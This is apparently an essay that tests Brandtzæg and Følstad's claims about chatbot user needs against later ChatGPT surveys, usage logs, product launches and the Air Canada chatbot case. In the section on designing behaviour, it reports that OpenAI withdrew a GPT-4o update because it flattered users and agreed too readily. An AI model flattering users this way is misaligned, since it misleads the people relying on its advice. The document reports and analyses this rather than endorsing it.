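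People probably wanted help with creative work and learning before ChatGPT, although the 2017 survey had no categories for either. Writers with writer's block and students who had trouble with difficult concepts turned to friends, teachers, books or a search engine. One respondent in 2017 was already using chatbots to practise conversation, which the researchers counted as a social motive. Skjuve, Brandtzæg and Følstad also point out that earlier research had found creativity was one of the reasons people used social media. ChatGPT changed what people could get from a chatbot, because it could write song lyrics or explain an essay topic in simpler words and intent-based chatbots could not.

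The wish for customisation was not new either. Three people in 2017 said they liked being able to set up a chatbot for their own tasks, and one said it became more efficient the more it knew about them. By 2026 users could customise chatbots much more. Identity is another old need. The 2018 essay includes it in its list of basic needs, but none of the main themes in the 2017 survey matched it. By the 2026 study, chatbots could do something to meet that need, and 10% of participants wanted the AI to be an extension of themselves.

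A better argument for new needs is that the technology itself has created new problems. The person who wanted to understand ChatGPT to keep a job would not have had that reason to study a weather bot. In the customisation study, 19% wanted more pushback, and several of them complained that standard AI systems flattered them or agreed too readily. Earlier chatbots, which often misunderstood requests, did not give people that problem. Still, people wanted job security and honest advice long before ChatGPT.

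Whether user needs have changed depends on how broadly one defines a need. Needs change with every product if they are as narrow as "help with debugging code in a chat window", but may never change if they are as broad as "information" or "social connection". Brandtzæg and Følstad used the broad definition in their list of basic needs, and by that standard their surveys do not support their title. The surveys do support the more modest claim that people now bring a wider range of tasks to chatbots.

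The title could still turn out to be right if using chatbots changes what people want. Media researchers have argued that people can develop new expectations through using a technology, and someone who gets used to instant, personal answers may become impatient with anything slower. In 2017 Brandtzæg and Følstad suspected that chatbot users wanted information more immediately than users of other media. But these surveys covered different people at different times, and researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether their needs change.

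### Confiding in a chatbot

In their 2018 essay, Brandtzæg and Følstad suggested that some users wanted to reveal intimate details privately, at any hour, without anyone judging them. These users might have been looking for connection with themselves more than with others.

In the 2017 motivation survey, one respondent vented to chatbots when feeling down, knowing that they were not real. In the 2023 survey, eight people used ChatGPT for mental health support, and four liked being able to ask things they would find embarrassing to ask a person. A respondent whom the researchers counted under productivity rather than social reasons also liked chatbots because "you won't feel stupid asking important questions". The 12% and 9% who gave social reasons may therefore understate how much people value not being judged.

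A larger survey by the polling company Ipsos BVA suggests a limit to the idea. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), 51% of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. But more found it easy to discuss them with friends (68%) or parents (61%).

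People may also turn to ChatGPT for reasons other than freedom from judgement. In Science Norway's *Young people prefer AI when they have questions about mental health*, Skjuve mentioned embarrassment as well as Norway's shortage of psychologists and long waiting times. Someone who writes to ChatGPT at night may be avoiding a human listener or may not have one available.

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg asked people to compare mental health advice from ChatGPT and from professionals without knowing which was which, and people favoured ChatGPT's advice. In a follow-up, participants knew the source. According to AlphaGalileo's *Mental health study* (2026), these participants seemed to prefer the professionals and to be more sceptical of AI, though the results were unclear and still unpublished. If the follow-up results are confirmed, knowing that a machine wrote the advice does not make people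 trust it more, even if some find a machine easier to ask.

The questionnaires have not settled the 2018 essay's open question about loneliness. One person in the 2023 survey used ChatGPT mainly "to feel less lonely", but that answer does not show whether it helped in the long run. The Norwegian students worried about emotional overdependence, and a few people in the customisation study had similar concerns about themselves. The 2026 study of user profiles also looks at well-being, but a link between chatbot use and well-being could arise because chatbots affect well-being or because unhappy people turn to chatbots. Separating these explanations would require measuring people's loneliness before they start using a chatbot and again months later, and comparing them with similar people who do not use one.

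## How the claims compare with language-model assistants in use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a large study of what people type to ChatGPT, was published in September 2025 and can be compared with the questionnaires. OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming examined consumer use from ChatGPT's launch to July 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the study at 1.5 million conversations, while a Harvard summary describes a sample of about 1.1 million from May 2024 to June 2025.

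Software removed personal details from the messages, and language models then sorted each one by topic, by whether it concerned work and by what the user wanted. The models had up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the sorting against human judgements of public chats, though even people can't always tell what a short message is for.

Most messages asked for practical guidance (28%), help with writing (28%) or information (21%). Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions. Two-thirds of the writing messages asked for editing, translation or other changes to text that the user supplied. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% and games and role play for 0.4%, according to a summary by United Nations University.

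OpenAI has since begun to publish such figures regularly. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined the October 2026 release, which covers a million messages a month from adults on individual plans.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
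| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that about one message in five now seeks information, roughly as many as involve writing. The data leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the fall in programming does not mean people have stopped using AI to write code.

Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that the new figures differ from those in the 2025 paper because OpenAI enlarged its sample and recalculated the earlier months. In the new series, non-work use rose from 48.4% at the start to 67.8% in September 2026. The 2025 paper put it at more than 70% in mid-2025, so comparing the two sources could wrongly suggest that work use was regaining ground.

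OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Messenger had about as many monthly users in 2018, but OpenAI's users come for the AI. The 2017 essay's argument depended on people adopting conversational interfaces, which they have since done.

### Where the logs and the questionnaires disagree

Surveys and usage logs both suggest that people mainly want practical help. Productivity ranked first in both of the Norwegian group's motivation surveys, and requests for guidance, writing and information make up most of the logged use. The shrinking share of work messages does not contradict this, because productivity in the surveys' broad sense includes getting a dinner recipe quickly.

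The 2023 survey and the OpenAI study differ more on social use. In the survey, 9% of ChatGPT users gave a social reason for using it, while 1.9% of messages in the study were about relationships or personal reflection. Both figures can be right, because the survey counted people and the study counted messages. Someone who confides in ChatGPT now and then may send most of their messages about other things, such as recipes and emails. The study's classifier also gives each message a single topic, so a question about sleeping badly after a divorce may count as health advice.

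Novelty was a motive for 51% of people in 2023, but a log doesn't show it. If someone asks for a sonnet just to see what happens, the log records a writing request.

In a second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By the end of the period these histories covered, users were mainly expressing themselves in about a fifth of conversations. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. For example, a Nigerian user had paid a huge sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do.

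OpenAI's classifier would probably count that message as "asking". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) limits "expressing" to messages that seek no information or action. By that definition, expressing made up 11% of messages over the whole 2025 study, and Cuthbertson's *What people are really using ChatGPT for* puts the later share at around 14%. The definition separates confiding from asking for help, though people often do both in the same message.

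Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also followed the same people over time, which the Norwegian questionnaires could not do. They compared the first and last three active months of 449 users, typically 20 months apart. The expressive share of users' conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and rose for 81% of users. This supports the phrase "changing user needs" better than anything in Brandtzæg and Følstad's own surveys. But ChatGPT also changed in those months, and people may have brought it needs they already had because it had become better at meeting them. The participants were paid online micro-workers willing to share their chat histories, so the change may be larger or smaller among other users.

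### Designing behaviour instead of replies

Designers of intent-based chatbots designed the conversation by writing the replies. ChatGPT's designers instead train the model, give it standing instructions and decide which tools it may use. They can test only a small sample of the resulting conversations.

This makes mistakes harder to trace. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. No designer had written the flattering replies, and OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to users' short-term feedback when it adjusted the model. In 2017 a developer could have fixed a bad reply by rewriting it, but OpenAI had to replace the model.

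The passenger from the earlier example wants to fly home early because her father is going into hospital. The 2017 chatbot could not use that information, but a language-model assistant can start from it. If she gives the assistant access to her email and the airline's booking system, it can find her reference, compare flights from Wednesday to Friday and check whether the airline waives its fee for family emergencies. It can then ask whether she would like the cheaper flight on Wednesday night.

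She still has to know that she can ask for all this. Gerling and colleagues point out that people now give general-purpose tools high-level instructions and refine the results through feedback, whereas earlier assistants needed precise commands. They argue that how useful a tool seems depends heavily on a person's interest in exploring how prompts affect answers. Curious people therefore have an advantage, which is a problem for a service that everyone has to use.

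OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. This suggests that people discover uses gradually, although the count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and some people may have had no earlier reason to translate a letter or plan a trip. The figures fit the 2017 essay's warning that a blank chat window hides what a service offers, but they do not measure how much users overlook.

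### Other companies' services inside the assistant

OpenAI has tried more than once to bring other companies into ChatGPT. In March 2023 it announced plugins from companies including Expedia and OpenTable, and it shut them down about a year later. In October 2025 it introduced apps that could show maps, lists and buttons within a conversation. At its September 2026 developer event it announced "plugin extensions", which Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes as full apps inside ChatGPT. Users can find them in a directory, and ChatGPT also recommends them during conversations.

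Følstad and Brandtzæg were therefore right that services would move into the conversation, although it took longer than enthusiasts expected in 2016. They were less right that companies would lose the chance to stand out through their interfaces, because a full app brings its own screens. OpenAI also lets people use their ChatGPT plan's usage allowance in some other companies' products, outside the chat. A Chinese-language account of the event, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by 赛博禅心 (2026), lists 16 such partners.

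The advice to design the whole service has become more important. If the passenger changes her flight through ChatGPT, the airline supplies the seats and the rules, but OpenAI runs the conversation. When she later phones the airline about her bag, the employee who answers may have no record of what the assistant told her. In 2017 a company could design its own chatbot to pass the conversation to its staff, but now the airline and OpenAI have to agree on how to do that.

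A chatbot's suggestions may also serve interests other than the user's. ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go plans, according to Rijo, so a user on either plan has some reason to ask whether ChatGPT suggested something because it suits her.

### Groups of people and agents

The call to design for several people and several machines looked speculative in 2017, but such products are now on sale. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats, where several people can talk to one another and to ChatGPT. In September 2026 it added "dots", agents that remember context and keep working over time, and a shared space where people can work with them. 赛博禅心 also lists shared tasks, dots that companies can set up for jobs such as accounting, and ChatGPT access within Slack and Teams.

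A lasting agent could watch for a cancellation and look for another seat before the passenger wakes up. Someone has to decide in advance whether it may also pay for one. If her brother joins the chat to plan the hospital visit, the assistant has to work out whose budget and dates to follow, and whether he should see what she told it privately about their father. Følstad and Brandtzæg listed these problems of shared conversation under ethics and privacy.

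It is unclear how many people use assistants this way. OpenAI offered dots first to subscribers on two of its more expensive plans, and its public usage data classify single messages, so they provide little information about groups. Products that reflect the third shift are now available, but there is not yet good evidence that most users have adopted them.

### One assistant and its fluent mistakes

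Brandtzæg and Følstad wrote about many chatbots, each with its own task. People now use one assistant for homework, questions about a rash and covering letters, but companies still use specialised chatbots for customer service.

People also used ChatGPT in a different place, on its own website and app, so a new chatbot did not need an existing messaging network to find an audience. Messaging companies could also shut out rivals. In January 2026 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from WhatsApp after Meta, WhatsApp's owner, barred general-purpose assistants from its service for businesses. Meta offers its own assistant on WhatsApp, so messaging did become one way of reaching AI.

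Gartner's forecast that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps was probably wrong. Companies rarely publish what they spend on each, so the forecast is hard to check directly. But in 2022 Gartner reported a survey in which 54% of respondents used a chatbot or similar system for customers. For the forecast to be right, nearly all of them would have had to spend more on it than on apps, unless many other companies were spending heavily on bots for their own staff.

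The essays also concentrated on failures that users could see. An intent-based chatbot that asks someone to rephrase for the third time has obviously failed. A language model is more likely to give some answer, and Gerling and colleagues warn that such answers can be persuasive but flawed. In the Norwegian banking experiment, visible breakdowns reduced users' trust in the chatbot, but someone who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to lose trust or check the answer.

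A real case closely resembles the flight example. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the answer and ordered it to pay compensation.

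The exchange took place the month ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably an older one with prepared replies. Language models can also give fluent wrong answers on subjects for which nobody prepared a reply. If an assistant can change the booking, the designer has to show the passenger which rule it relied on and get her consent first. A page with the fare, the conditions and a "confirm" button does this better than another friendly message.

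### Whether chat is the right interface

That button leads to a more basic objection, that Følstad and Brandtzæg mistook chat, a temporary form, for the important change. Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, made this case in *AI: First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023). He argued that people using command-based software tell the computer what to do one step at a time, while people using generative AI state the result they want and leave the steps to the machine. He thought chat had serious usability problems, because many people find it hard to describe what they need in writing, and he expected future systems to keep many graphical elements.

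Later work supports him on the graphical elements. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues at Google (2025) had a language model answer each request with a small interactive page instead of a block of text. Raters strongly preferred these pages to ordinary text answers when they ignored generation time, although pages made by human experts did better still. OpenAI's recent products also rely on graphical elements. Shipper describes new ChatGPT tools for documents, slides and spreadsheets, which people have to look at to use.

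The passenger might do best to state her request in a sentence. The assistant would interpret it and make her a small calendar showing the prices and the airline's conditions for family emergencies. Designers would still need their old layout skills, partly to set rules for screens that a model generates. This counts against the 2017 essay if the essay means that conversation will replace the screen. Brandtzæg and Følstad partly anticipated the problem in their 2018 remarks on buttons.

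However, Nielsen's own formula does not fit everything people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. This compares use in different settings, so it does not show that users increasingly hand over whole tasks, as the title suggests. Cuthbertson reports that "doing" fell by more than 10 percentage points in a year in the 2025 study, to about 35% of messages, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found no growth in delegated tasks over three years. Some delegation has probably moved to Codex and company accounts, which these figures leave out.

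At the end of the 2025 study, users asked for information or advice in just over half of their messages. People who ask for advice often cannot yet state the result they want, and talking helps them work it out. The passenger might ask for a Thursday flight, mention that the operation is at eight that morning, and only then realise she needs to leave on Wednesday.
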